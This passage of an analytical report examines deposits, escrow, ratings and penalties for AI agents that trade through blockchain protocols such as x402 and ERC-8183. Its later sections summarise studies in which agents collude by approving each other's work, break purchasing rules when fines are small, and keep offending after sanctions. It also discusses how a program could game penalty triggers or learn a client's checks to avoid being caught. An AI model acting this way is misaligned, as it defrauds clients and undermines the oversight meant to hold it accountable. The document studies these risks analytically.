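The left side is largest for the agent with the best possible reputation, whose volume is v(1,1). Cheating therefore doesn't pay at any volume if kS is at least

[θ − f − kR/v(1,1)]/(1 − a).

Suppose a cheat can take half the volume (θ = 0.5), the fee is 5% (f = 0.05), locking up a deposit costs 2% per period (a = 0.02), and starting again costs 5% of the largest volume. The threshold is (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.05)/0.98, or about 0.41. If the top agent handles $10,000 per period, it needs a deposit of about $4,080, which leaves it with roughly $418 for the period whether it cheats or not. An agent with half that volume needs a deposit of only 36% of its volume, because starting again still costs it $500.

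In this model, an agent that cheats always forfeits its deposit. If it forfeited the deposit only half the time, the deposit would have to be about twice as large, for the same reason as in the formula for a single task.

### When reputation is enough

The 41% threshold ignores future business. The simplest way to include it is to treat reputations as fixed, so that an honest agent keeps its volume forever and an agent that starts over stays at a newcomer's volume. If a dollar in the next period is worth β today, honest work is worth (f − a·kS)v/(1 − β) in total. The table applies this to the top agent, using the same illustrative numbers. The last column shows the deposit that would keep agents of every size honest.

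| Value today of $1 next period | Volume under a new name | Value of honest work, no deposit | Value of cheating, no deposit | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 cents | $100 | $10,000 | $4,595 | None |
| 95 cents | $2,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | 20% of volume |
| 80 cents | $100 | $2,500 | $4,520 | 22% of volume |

Reputation is enough when the agent values future income highly and a new name attracts little business. If a new name immediately attracts $2,000 of business, the agent is better off stealing and starting again every time. It also steals if it values a dollar next period at only 80 cents, perhaps because clients come rarely. All its future fees are then worth $2,500.

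When agents place that lower value on the future, those that handle less than about $1,900 stay honest and larger ones steal. Without a deposit, a better reputation makes stealing more tempting whenever θ is greater than f/(1 − β), which is when the agent can steal more of each dollar entrusted to it than all its future fees on that dollar are worth. A client that chooses the agent with the best record may then be choosing the one most likely to steal.

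The threat is also weaker if the agent can keep its old name after cheating. In one version of the model, a theft counts as a single bad rating and the track record remains. If each period's rating makes up a tenth of the score, one theft lowers the score by a tenth. Under the volume formula in the paper's simulations, the agent then loses only about 5% of its business. In the simulations, agents generally had reason to cheat in fewer situations when cheating forced them to start again from almost nothing. A marketplace should therefore close the account of an agent that has stolen, not just let clients leave a bad review.

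### What the deposit costs honest agents

A deposit that is expensive to hold can make cheating more attractive. In the model with fixed reputations, this can happen to high-volume agents when a is greater than 1 − β, because an agent that never retires then pays more to keep a dollar locked up than the dollar it would forfeit by cheating.

This doesn't necessarily make honest agents cheat. As long as an agent's fee exceeds the cost of its deposit, a larger deposit never makes cheating profitable where it wasn't before, though it may reduce how much more the agent gains by being honest. Paying interest on deposits would lower a and make them more effective. The model does not cover deposits so expensive that they use up the whole fee, which could well lead agents to cheat.

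Deposits can also lower the quality of honest work. An agent invests in quality to get better ratings and more business, but if its deposit rises in proportion to its volume, each extra dollar of business is worth less to it. In the illustration, a 41% deposit costs 0.8% of volume and cuts the agent's margin from 5% to 4.2%. *Tempting the Agent* proves that a larger deposit never raises the quality of an agent that always stays honest, and may lower it. It recommends the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. A flat deposit would avoid this effect because it would cost the same however much business the agent attracted, but it would become too small as the agent grew.

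The model also predicts that agents with high ratings try less hard, since they have less to gain from a higher rating. Agents with longer track records try harder, because a better rating brings them more business.

These results depend on strong simplifications. A given quality always earns the same rating, so an honest agent can't lose its reputation through bad luck, and the evaluator never makes a mistake. The formulas for fixed reputations are only approximate when reputations change slowly. In the simulations, they were almost exact when each period made up 0.1% of the score, but became less accurate as this share rose to 20%. An agent that can rebuild its reputation quickly loses less by cheating than the table suggests.

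The model also assumes that ratings are honest, which is doubtful for AI agents. Aspern, a service that tracks these agents on public blockchains, attributes 38% of the ratings it has read to ten addresses. An owner that can rate its own agents can build a reputation easily, so it has less to lose by abandoning one.

### Smaller deposits for agents with more to lose

A client can combine the two remedies, because a thief who is caught loses both the deposit and the future business. If the agent in the running example expects 20 more jobs worth $40 each, it already has $800 to lose, so a deposit of $1,100 is enough instead of $1,900.

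In *Promise*, Harz, Gudgeon and colleagues propose using an agent's future earnings to reduce its deposit in blockchain systems, partly because large deposits restrict the work to wealthy agents. Their *Balance* (2019) adjusts deposits over time and lets agents that behave well put up less. The thesis *Security and efficiency of collateral in decentralized finance* applied both proposals to XCLAIM, a system that connects different blockchains, where they reduced deposits by up to 10% under conservative assumptions.

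Basing the discount on past behavior is risky, because the prospect of losing future income is what deters an agent. An agent that has completed 500 jobs but plans to retire after the next one has no future business to lose, so it should still post the full $1,900 deposit.

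## How do marketplaces for AI agents combine deposits and charges?

AI agents can already hire and pay one another through public protocols, most of which run on blockchains. The best-known protocols charge the client for each request or hold its payment in escrow. They don't require a deposit from the agent doing the work, but several newer proposals do.

### x402: a payment for each request

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, released x402 in May 2025 and later contributed it to the Linux Foundation, according to API Evangelist's *x402*. The name comes from 402, a long-neglected code that web servers can send to request payment.

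Suppose a program requests a weather forecast that costs one cent. The server replies with code 402 and the price. The program signs an order to transfer one cent, usually in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and sends the request again. A company acting as a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to a blockchain, and pays the transaction cost. The buyer is often an AI agent spending its user's money, but here the buyer is the client and the weather service is the agent.

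The facilitator in x402 never holds the money, as the web infrastructure company Cloudflare explains in its documentation. So there is no escrow or deposit to draw on if something goes wrong. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran x402's software on a test blockchain and deliberately disrupted some payments for *SoK*, a survey of 12 systems and standards for AI agents. When the service did the work before the payment went through, it could end up unpaid. When the service took the payment first, the buyer could pay and get nothing, and trying again didn't help.

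A client that pays for one small request at a time risks little on each payment. If it split the $100 job into 1,000 requests at 10 cents each, it would never have more than 10 cents of payment at risk. But the agent could leave at any point and keep what it had earned, like a freelancer paid by milestones. Small payments also don't protect the $1,000 that the job gives the agent access to.

x402 also has an "upto" option, in which the buyer authorizes a maximum and the service charges for actual use. The buyer then has to trust the service's count. With "batch-settlement", described in the documentation of x402, the buyer's money sits in escrow and the seller redeems many small charges together. This saves transaction costs, but the money in escrow is still the client's.

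### How many x402 payments are real purchases?

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each on average. In 21% of them, the money went from a wallet to itself or circulated within a closed group of wallets. In another 64%, the buyer and seller belonged to the same group of linked wallets, for example because one source had funded them all. Some of these payments may be legitimate, since a platform that manages wallets for many users would create the same links. The remaining 15% went to a seller with no visible link to the buyer.

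By value, at most $20.3 million was not provably circular, and only $187,861 provably reached a service listed in x402's main catalog. The value of real purchases lies somewhere between these two figures.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), using data collected in August 2026, found only 11.6 million payments on Base, worth $639,049. Its list of facilitators was somewhat shorter, but this probably can't explain such a large gap, so the two studies may also cover different periods. The smaller count includes 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, or about five sellers for every buyer, which would be odd in an ordinary market.

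Fake payments cost the sender almost nothing because the facilitator pays the transaction cost, which averages about a quarter of a cent. An operator that wants to look busy can therefore pay itself millions of times. A one-cent fee on each payment would have cost the senders of the 116 million circular or linked payments about $1.2 million. But someone buying a single request for a tenth of a cent would pay eleven times as much.

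### ERC-8183: escrow and an evaluator

Larger jobs need more protection than x402 offers. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard escrow contract for jobs between agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The proposal dates from February 2026 and is still a draft.

For the $100 job, the client would name an evaluator and a deadline, agree on the price with the agent and pay $100 into the contract. After that, the client can't withdraw it on its own. Once the agent submits its work, only the evaluator can approve it, which releases the payment, or reject it, which refunds the client. The client also gets its money back if the deadline passes without a decision.

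The agent doesn't have to put up anything, so the contract gives it the same incentives as the escrow in the running example.

The rules also let the client act as its own evaluator. The client can then read a finished report, reject it and recover its $100 after the agent has spent $60 on the work. The contract provides no way to appeal. The agent suffers the same loss if an independent evaluator never responds, because the client gets its refund at the deadline.

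Virtuals, a platform for AI agents, uses this kind of escrow in its Agent Commerce Protocol. Delphi Digital, a research firm, describes four phases: an agent proposes a task, the two sides negotiate the terms, a contract holds the payment while the work is done, and an evaluator agent decides whether to release it. Forkast warns against confusing this with a protocol with the same initials that handled checkout inside ChatGPT and came from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe.

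### When the agent handles the client's money

ERC-8183 gives an example much like the job with access to $1,000. A client wants to exchange one digital currency for another, so the contract keeps the fee in escrow but sends the money for the exchange straight to the agent. The agent must hand over the new currency to submit its work.

With a $100 fee and $1,000 to exchange, an agent that never submits anything can keep the $1,000, and the client gets back only its $100 fee at the deadline. The submission rule prevents the agent from collecting the fee without delivering, but it doesn't protect the $1,000.

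Another weakness in the example is that the contract returns the new currency to the agent if the evaluator rejects the work or misses the deadline, even though the agent bought it with the client's money. An agent that carries out the exchange properly therefore earns $100 if the evaluator approves but ends up with about $1,000 if the evaluator doesn't, so it could profit by bribing the evaluator to do nothing.

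ERC-8183 lets a client attach a program, called a hook, to a job. A hook can block a step until some condition is met, so a client could use one to require a deposit from the agent. For example, the hook could stop the client's money from moving until the agent had locked up $1,900.

The escrow contract deliberately doesn't call the hook when a job expires, so that a faulty or malicious hook can't block the client's refund. An agent that abandons a job often lets it expire, so the program holding the deposit would have to check for expired jobs separately. The client also chooses the hook, so the agent should inspect it before sending any money, because the client could write one that lets it take the deposit.

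### What keeps the evaluator honest?

Sun and colleagues also tested the ERC-8183 contract on simple document tasks whose results a program could check. They set up cases in which the evaluator approved bad work, rejected good work or didn't respond. When the evaluator could decide freely, the contract paid for all 12 bad submissions and only 8 of the 16 good ones. When the evaluator was a program that checked the result, the contract paid for none of the bad submissions, but still only 8 of the good ones. It paid for all 16 good submissions once the agent could start the check itself.

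These cases are deliberately difficult, so they don't measure how often evaluators fail, but they show that a reliable check isn't enough if nobody has to run it. No program can decide whether a report or a design is acceptable, so the client and agent still have to trust someone's judgment.

How evaluators are paid can make this worse. In the code published with ERC-8183, the operator of the contract can set a fee for the evaluator, which comes out of the payment when the evaluator approves a job. If the evaluator rejects the job, the client gets a full refund. With a 5% fee, the evaluator would earn $5 for approving the $100 job and nothing for rejecting it. Paying the evaluator the same amount for either verdict would remove this bias.

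*SoK* (2026), another survey with the same short title, covers the security of AI agents in commerce and lists four ways to corrupt an evaluator. The agent can bribe it, or the agent's owner can secretly run it. An attacker can also register many evaluators to raise the odds that a client picks one of them, or substitute its own evaluator while the client is setting up the job.

In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, one contributor proposes that evaluators put up deposits too. A partly random draw, weighted by deposit size, would assign evaluators to jobs so that a client couldn't choose a friendly evaluator. The contributor notes that an evaluator must stand to lose more than it could gain from corruption.

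The evaluator's deposit can need to be large, by the same arithmetic as for agents. An agent that has done no work on the $100 job would pay up to $100 for an approval. If someone discovers and proves one corrupt verdict in five, the evaluator needs a deposit of at least $500. Someone also has to decide that the evaluator was wrong, and a dishonest evaluator might be able to bribe that person too.

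### ERC-8004: identities, ratings and checks

ERC-8183 leaves reputation to a separate draft standard. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, propose three public registries that give agents identities, store clients' ratings and record the results of checks by independent validators. Validators might stake their own money and rerun the agent's work, but ERC-8004 doesn't provide for the deposit. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a fuller version of the text, leaves rewards and forfeiture to whoever runs the validation service and doesn't cover payments.

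Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 until May 13. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Many of the reviewers looked like fake accounts under common control.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
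| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Ratings this cheap are a poor reason to reduce a deposit. If good ratings cut the $1,900 deposit by $800, a thief could get the reduction for a few cents.

Reviewers can attach a receipt to show that they paid the agent, but an owner who pays his own agent through x402 gets a receipt too. Owners can also sell an agent's identity, so a client may be dealing with someone who bought it after another owner had earned the ratings.

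The validation registry might have been more useful for deposits, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on any of the three blockchains.

### A $10 currency exchange with a deposit and insurance

Under Hua and colleagues' Agentic Risk Standard, the fee always goes into escrow. If the agent also has to handle the client's money, the client can insure that money with an underwriter, which may require a deposit from the agent.

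Hua and colleagues illustrate this with a user named Andy, whose software assistant hires an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

1. The assistant offers a fee of 50 cents. The agent asks for $2, and they sign an agreement that sets the fee, the deadline and the conditions for success.
2. The assistant puts the $2 in escrow.
3. The agent asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter sets a premium of 20 cents and requires a $1 deposit from the agent.
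4. Andy pays the premium and the agent locks up its deposit.
5. The assistant approves the release of the $10, and either Andy or the underwriter must approve it too.
6. The agent exchanges the money through a bank and submits the receipt.
7. The evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the exchange succeeded, the agent receives its $2 fee and gets its $1 deposit back.

If the agent steals the $10, Andy gets the $2 fee back and claims his loss from the underwriter, which pays up to the policy limit. The agent forfeits its $1, which covers part of the underwriter's cost.

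The underwriter may refuse to cover the job, the agent may refuse to post the deposit, or Andy may decline to pay the premium. In any of these cases, Andy can cancel the job or explicitly accept the risk himself. If he cancels before the agent receives the $10, the agent gets its deposit back, and the agreement determines whether Andy gets back any premium he has paid.

The $1 deposit is far too small to deter theft. Before the cost of the work, an honest agent earns $2, while one that takes the $10 and loses its deposit gains $9. Even if the evaluator caught every thief, the deposit would have to be $8. If it caught only half, and the thieves it missed also collected the fee, the deposit would have to be $18.

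The insurance protects Andy even if the agent has no reason to be honest, but the underwriter then has to price the risk correctly. Each theft costs the underwriter $9 after it takes the deposit, so a 20-cent premium covers its losses only if fewer than about one agent in 45 steals. Like compulsory insurance, this arrangement can compensate the client without making the agent more careful.

Three of the seven authors work for companies that would probably gain if clients trusted agents with more money. Ian Kaufman and Chandler Fang are from t54.ai, which publishes the standard's code, and Bryan Lim is from Virtuals and helped write ERC-8183. The other four are from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind and two universities.

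### What the simulation assumes

Hua and colleagues tested the standard on 5,000 simulated jobs in which an agent handled a client's money. The agents failed 15% of the time on average, though some were much riskier than others. If an insured job failed, the client got all its money back.

The underwriter asks risky agents for larger deposits. If the agent has a probability p of failing, the deposit is a share s of the client's money, where

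s = 1/(1 + e^(−k(p − m))).

Here m is the risk at which the deposit equals half the client's money, and k determines how steeply the deposit rises around that point. For a job involving an amount M, the premium is

p(1 − s)M(1 + λ),

where λ is the loading, the underwriter's markup for costs and profit. The deposit covers part of any loss, so the client pays a premium only on the rest.

Suppose an agent has a 15% chance of causing its client a $100 loss. With m at 20% and k at 10, the agent must post about $38. With no loading, the premium is about $9.30, which is less than the client's expected loss of $15. With a loading of 1, the premium doubles to about $18.70, and the client does better without the insurance. Clients of safer agents stop buying at a lower loading, because a smaller deposit leaves more of the loss for the premium to cover. If the chance of failure is 5%, the client declines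 once the loading exceeds about 0.22.

This explains the main result. As the loading rose from 0 to 1, clients went from choosing insurance for 44.6% of jobs to choosing it for 12.6%. Compared with a market without insurance, clients' losses were 61% lower at a loading of 0 and 24% lower at a loading of 1.

These losses don't include the premiums, so the figures overstate how much clients gained. If the underwriter adds no markup (loading), premiums equal the payments it expects to make beyond what forfeited deposits cover. Clients as a group then fund those payments themselves, and only the forfeited deposits bring in money from outside. Insurance can still be worth buying, since a client may prefer a small, certain cost to an occasional large loss.

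The underwriter finished $1,412 in debt with no loading, but had $3,419 left with a loading of 0.1. Hua and colleagues conclude that the underwriter needs a positive loading to survive. But in these runs it knew each agent's true risk, so it would break even on average without a loading. The debt was therefore bad luck, and other random draws might have produced a profit. A real underwriter would still need a margin to cover its expenses and runs of bad luck.

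The simulation is also weak evidence about deposits, because Hua and colleagues assumed how agents would respond to them. They set the chance that an agent posts the deposit at 90% when the deposit is close to zero, and the chance falls steadily to 10% when the deposit equals the client's money. In the $100 example, about 60% of agents would post the $38 deposit. If an agent refuses, half the clients cancel the job and the rest go ahead without insurance.

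Nobody measured these percentages in a real market. If most agents were willing to post full deposits, for example because they got them back within minutes, many more jobs would be insured under the same rules. If agents refused even small deposits, few jobs would be insured, however cheap the insurance was.

The model also assumes that an agent fails just as often with a large deposit at stake as with none. The simulation therefore can't show whether deposits make agents behave better, only how they shift losses from the underwriter to the agent and how many jobs clients might cancel as a result.

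### Disputes in which both sides risk money

Hua and colleagues' standard allows for an arbiter but leaves most of the procedure to the agreement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes a fuller procedure. The agent posts a deposit before it starts. A client that wants to challenge the result must post a matching bond, and a panel can then decide the dispute.

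The bond discourages clients from inventing complaints. Suppose the winner of a dispute takes the loser's money, and the agent in the running example has posted $1,900. A client that wins gets $1,900 and its $100 payment back, while a client that loses forfeits $1,900. The client gains on average only if it has at least a 49% chance of winning, so a false complaint isn't worthwhile unless the panel wrongly upholds such complaints almost half the time.

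But the same rule deters honest clients with weak evidence. A client that has lost $1,000 but has only a 40% chance of convincing the panel does better not to complain. Fewer thieves then lose their deposits, so the deposit has to be larger to deter theft, and the client's matching bond grows with it. The rule also prevents clients that can't raise $1,900 from complaining.

A smaller bond would let more clients complain. With a $200 bond, a client needs only a 9% chance of winning for a complaint to be worthwhile, but invented complaints would also be profitable if the panel wrongly upheld more than 9% of them. The right size therefore depends on how reliable the panel is, and a matching bond makes most sense if the panel often makes mistakes.

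For some computations, a program can replace the panel. In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer describes AgentChain, a system on Base in which an agent locks up collateral before returning a result. Anyone can challenge the result within a set time. The agent and the challenger then compare their records of the computation to find the first step where they disagree. Each round narrows the search to about an eighth of the remaining steps, so they can find a single disputed step among four billion in 11 rounds.

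The system then checks that one step, and the side that got it wrong loses its bond to the other. Judging even a very long computation therefore takes little computing. This method requires a task that gives the same result every time, so it can't be used to determine whether a report is well written or whether an agent copied a customer list.

### Charges for dropping a task

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a penalty for abandoning a task. If an agent drops a task and the client has to auction it again, the agent may have to pay the difference in price. If the replacement for the $100 job costs $130, the agent owes $30. An agent with a much better offer can still leave without making the client pay more.

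This sum is based on the client's actual loss, so a court is less likely to reject it as a penalty. But it leaves out the cost of the delay, and nobody knows the amount until the second auction, so a client that wants to secure it with a deposit has to guess what a replacement will cost. If the original price was $100, the deposit was $30 and the replacement costs $180, the client has to collect the remaining $50 afterwards from whatever the agent still has.

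The contract could also name a backup agent and automatically transfer the task to it if the original agent misses a deadline for proving its progress. This would shorten the delay, although the backup would presumably require payment for staying available.

Agents that are barely qualified for a task might also pass it back and forth. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods before a new auction and fees that rise when a task changes hands often. A rising fee makes sense because a task may need to be reassigned once, but reassigning it ten times wastes everyone's effort.

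They propose mandatory oversight and limits on the value of each transaction for agents with a poor or short record. A low enough limit can replace a deposit. In the running example, a $200 limit keeps the agent with $300 honest.

### A deposit for each subtask

AgentCity, the proposal with the $324,000 deposit, attaches deposits to the subtasks of a larger job. A client using ERC-8183 would have to write its own program to take any deposit.

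Dividing a job can reduce the total that agents have to lock up in deposits. Suppose four agents each do a quarter of the $100 job, and only one needs access to the $1,000. The other three need only small deposits to deter them from abandoning the work. If all four had access to the money, each would need a deposit large enough to deter theft.

The agent with access to the money has only $25 of pay to lose, so at 50% detection it must post a deposit of $1,975 instead of the $1,900 needed before. Locking that up for a week costs $3.80, which is 38% of the $10 it earns after costs. For an agent doing the whole job, locking up the deposit takes only 9% of its earnings. The client may therefore have to pay more for the risky subtask, unless the agent can finish it and get its deposit back quickly.

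Choosing a deposit against abandonment is also harder. If one agent drops a $25 subtask that the other three are waiting for, it can hold up the whole $100 job. A deposit based on the price of the subtask would be too small, and one based on the whole job might deter an agent that expects to earn $10.

### What is in use

Sun and colleagues found that none of the 12 systems and standards they examined fully ensured either that clients paid only for acceptable work or that honest agents could get acceptable work approved. A few of the 12 already use deposits. Olas has a registry of services backed by bonds. Bittensor, a network that rewards AI services, gives participants with larger stakes more influence over scoring, so its stakes are closer to an evaluator's deposit than to one from the agent doing the work.

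| Design | Deposit from the agent | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | None | In use |
| Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol | None in the basic escrow | In use |
| ERC-8183 | None, but a client can add one | Draft standard with published code |
| ERC-8004 | Left to validation services | Draft; identity and rating registries in use, no validation registry found by May 2026 |
| AgentChain | Locked before the result | In operation, according to its developer |
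| Agentic Risk Standard | Set by the underwriter | Published code, tested in a simulation |
| Intelligent AI Delegation | Locked before the work | Proposal |
| AgentCity | Set for each subtask | Proposal |

The lack of deposits matters little for the average x402 payment of 32 cents, since locking up and returning a deposit could easily cost more than the client might lose. A missing deposit matters much more when an escrow contract releases $1,000 to the agent but can refund only the $100 fee.

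## Does the threat of losing money deter a software agent?

Suppose a program takes the $100 job and its operator, the company that runs it, puts up the deposit. The threat of losing the deposit could deter the program from stealing, or it could lead the operator to choose and supervise the program more carefully. If the client loses money anyway, the deposit can be used to repay the client. Only deterring the program requires the program itself to respond to money.

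### When the program makes a mistake

Most of the calculations so far concern agents that decide to steal. A program may instead lose the client's $1,000 by misreading an account number, and a threat can't deter it from something it didn't decide to do. At best, the threat could make it decline work when it's unsure. Language models seem to be bad at this. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' stated confidence stayed about the same when the penalty for wrong answers rose. That is reasonable, since a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but the models also gave answers they should have withheld.

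The threat of losing money can affect the operator's decisions, such as which model to use. Suppose the program accidentally sends the $1,000 to a stranger in 5% of jobs, and a better model would reduce this to 1% but add $20 to the cost of each job. If each mistake costs the operator a $1,000 deposit and the $100 payment, the better model prevents an average of $44 in losses per job, which is more than the extra $20, so the operator upgrades. If there is no deposit and the client can recover only $300 afterwards, each mistake costs the operator $400, including the lost payment. The better model then prevents only $16 in losses per job, so the operator keeps the cheaper one.

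Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyze a similar hidden choice. The client can't see which model the operator uses or how much computing it pays for, but can offer the operator a share of the result's value. The operator switches models once its share passes a threshold. In simulations based on real models' test scores, clients and operators that learned by trial and error reached contracts close to the predicted one. The study concerns rewards, but a deposit that the operator loses after a bad result should influence the same choice.

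For a deposit to work this way, the operator has to forfeit it whenever the client's money goes missing, even if nobody meant any harm. The contract must also give the forfeited deposit to the client. Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026), a statement from a blockchain network, says the draft ERC-8183 standard leaves open where that deposit goes. Destroying it would punish the operator just as much, but the client would still be $1,000 poorer. Paying the client, as we saw, tempts it to invent losses.

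### Alston's case for bonds

Eric Alston, a legal scholar at the University of Wyoming, argues for compulsory deposits in *Whom Do You Sue?*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026). A lawsuit requires a defendant whom the victim can identify and who can pay, but an operator may be anonymous, out of money or beyond the court's reach. Many programs that are harmless individually may also cause damage together, leaving no obvious culprit.

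Alston would require programs to have a credential backed by a bond before they could act in a marketplace. The marketplace would hold the bond, take it automatically when a defined event occurred, and use the credential to exclude the offender. He argues that this affects an "optimizing" program, one that chooses whatever best serves its objective, more directly than a lawsuit could. The loss is immediate, follows a fixed rule instead of a court's interpretation of the law, and comes out of resources the program controls.

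A quick penalty could matter a good deal for a program that runs for an hour, since a court would rule long after the program had shut down. But a fixed rule works only for breaches that a computer can detect.

Alston points out that blockchain networks and large commercial marketplaces already use automatic penalties. An earlier paper, *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025), explains that blockchain networks introduced forfeiture because rewards alone gave participants too little reason to perform in good faith. These examples show that automatic forfeiture is practical, but they are weaker evidence that it deters programs, because the people who own the deposits can respond to the threat themselves.

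Alston also warns that any penalty rule "becomes a term in the objective" that the program pursues, and that programs adapt to a rule faster and more completely than people usually do. For example, if a contract takes $30 from an agent that submits nothing by the deadline, a program can keep the money by submitting a blank page. He therefore compares which triggers resist manipulation and where people still need to judge, rather than proposing an "optimal" bond.

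The same problem affects the formulas for the $100 job, which treat the detection probability as fixed. If a program worked out which checks the client runs and cut its chance of being caught from 50% to 25%, the necessary deposit would rise from $1,900 to $3,900. Kolt (2026) similarly doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be enough for AI agents, because these agents act very fast and people can't interpret their decisions.

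### Who loses the money?

A person who forfeits a deposit has less money afterwards and knows it. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an August 2026 essay, Pearson and the economist Tyler Cowen write that it is less clear what losing a deposit would mean for a program. The essay is about programs that nobody can trace to a responsible person or company, for example because the creator has died or is hiding behind a shell company.

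An AI agent is basically code that repeatedly calls a language model. The same code can call several models, and the same model can work with different code and memories. Pearson calls the gap between what makes a decision and what pays for it "the incidence problem".

Suppose a program steals $1,000 from a client on Monday, and on Tuesday its operator restarts it with an empty memory. On Wednesday the client discovers the theft and keeps the deposit. The restarted program can't learn from this loss because it has no record of the theft. The deposit could have deterred Monday's program only if that program knew about it and cared what happened to the account after its own run ended. A deposit has no advantage over a later penalty here, since the agent loses the money after the theft either way.

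Copies of a program that share one account raise a similar problem. If ten copies all try to maximize the account's balance, we can treat them as a single agent with ten jobs. But if each copy tries only to finish its own task, it may have no reason to care about a deposit that the others also depend on.

The operator can also replace the model while the deposit stays in the same account. The new model may not need a new deposit, but it may respond quite differently to the threat of losing the existing one. If it keeps its predecessor's memory, it may inherit bad habits too. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had learned to approve each other's work against the rules kept doing so after the researchers stopped rewarding it. They stopped when both lost their memories.

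*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes solving this with an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that would outlast all these changes and own the resources its programs need. A program would act for the corporation by signing with a secret cryptographic key. The programs would have a reason to protect the corporation's money, because losing it would leave them with fewer resources.

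Pearson objects that a program could act outside its corporation, spread its activities over several corporations, or leak the signing key so that a signature no longer identified anyone. It might also edit its own instructions to ignore fines. The proposal also assumes a human owner on record, which an untraceable program doesn't have.

These objections are much weaker when a known operator has put up the deposit. The operator still exists after the agent restarts, and presumably wants its money back. Relying on an operator also fits how the law has treated other nonhuman entities. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that these entities, from Roman associations to modern corporations, have always acted through people whom the law could find, question and replace.

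Even without an operator, a deposit can compensate the victim. Pearson considers compensation easier to verify than deterrence, since it only requires that there be enough money and that someone can reach it. Pearson expects financial penalties to restrain programs that already mostly behave well, but doubts that they would stop malicious ones.

Someone would still have to force an untraceable program to post the deposit. Broughel, in *operation chokepoint for ai agents*, points out that the law can do this only through the companies the program deals with, such as computing providers and payment firms. He suggests these companies could also collect a small fee on each transaction. Like other per-action fees, this would mainly discourage large-scale abuse.

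### How language models respond to payoffs

Some models follow stated payoffs very closely. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) let an agent choose between earning 0.35 points from a small task of its own and paying a fee to find a hazard that threatened another agent. Finding the hazard earned the team one point, and the agent kept a share of it. With a fee of 0.10, a selfish agent should help only if its share is above 45%. Malenfant varied the share and used nine fees, with 3,015 decisions per model.

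GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the break-even point and always helped when it was just above. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping would lose it points, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. A deposit calculated from what an agent could gain by cheating would work well for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Claude Fable 5 may not need one, at least in situations like this.

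Fines can also make models behave worse. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental rule applied to the purchase, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. They tested three wordings of the rule at four levels of enforcement and ran each combination 25 times. At the level with a small fine, the assistant was told that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, so breaking the rule would save the company money on average.

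The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier. Some prompts said that the law required one, while others only mentioned that a regulation covered the purchase.

| Model | Required, no fine | Required, small fine | Mentioned, no fine | Mentioned, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
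| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

When told that certification was required, an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect of the small fine to the Haifa day-care experiment, where more parents came late after a fine was introduced. However, the prompts with a small fine also indicated weak enforcement, and the models may have been reacting to that.

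The company would have paid these fines, so the experiment tested how a program weighs its user's money. A deposit would likewise be the operator's money. If the operator tells its program to maximize profit and mentions a $500 deposit, the program may conclude that taking $1,000 is worth losing the deposit. Other information can matter as much as the size of the fine. When Grok read that another company had been fined, its compliance under the weak wording and small fine rose from 8% to 92%.

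### Punishing agents in simulated societies

In several simulations, agents kept misbehaving after a penalty, but this doesn't always contradict the theory. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) put ten Grok agents in a simulated town where they could report crimes. One agent, instructed to create conflict, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, it typically committed another crime within one simulated hour.

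Crime was still profitable in this town. Intimidating someone earned 80 points and a proven report took away 210, but the agents reported only about a third of crimes. The expected penalty was therefore about 69 points, even if every report was proven. By the formula for a single breach, the penalty would have had to be about 240 points to offset the gain. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when reports relied on witnesses and 11 when a signed record could prove them, which suggests that greater certainty of proof may have deterred some of them. However, there were only five runs of each kind, and two of the three researchers had designed the record system.

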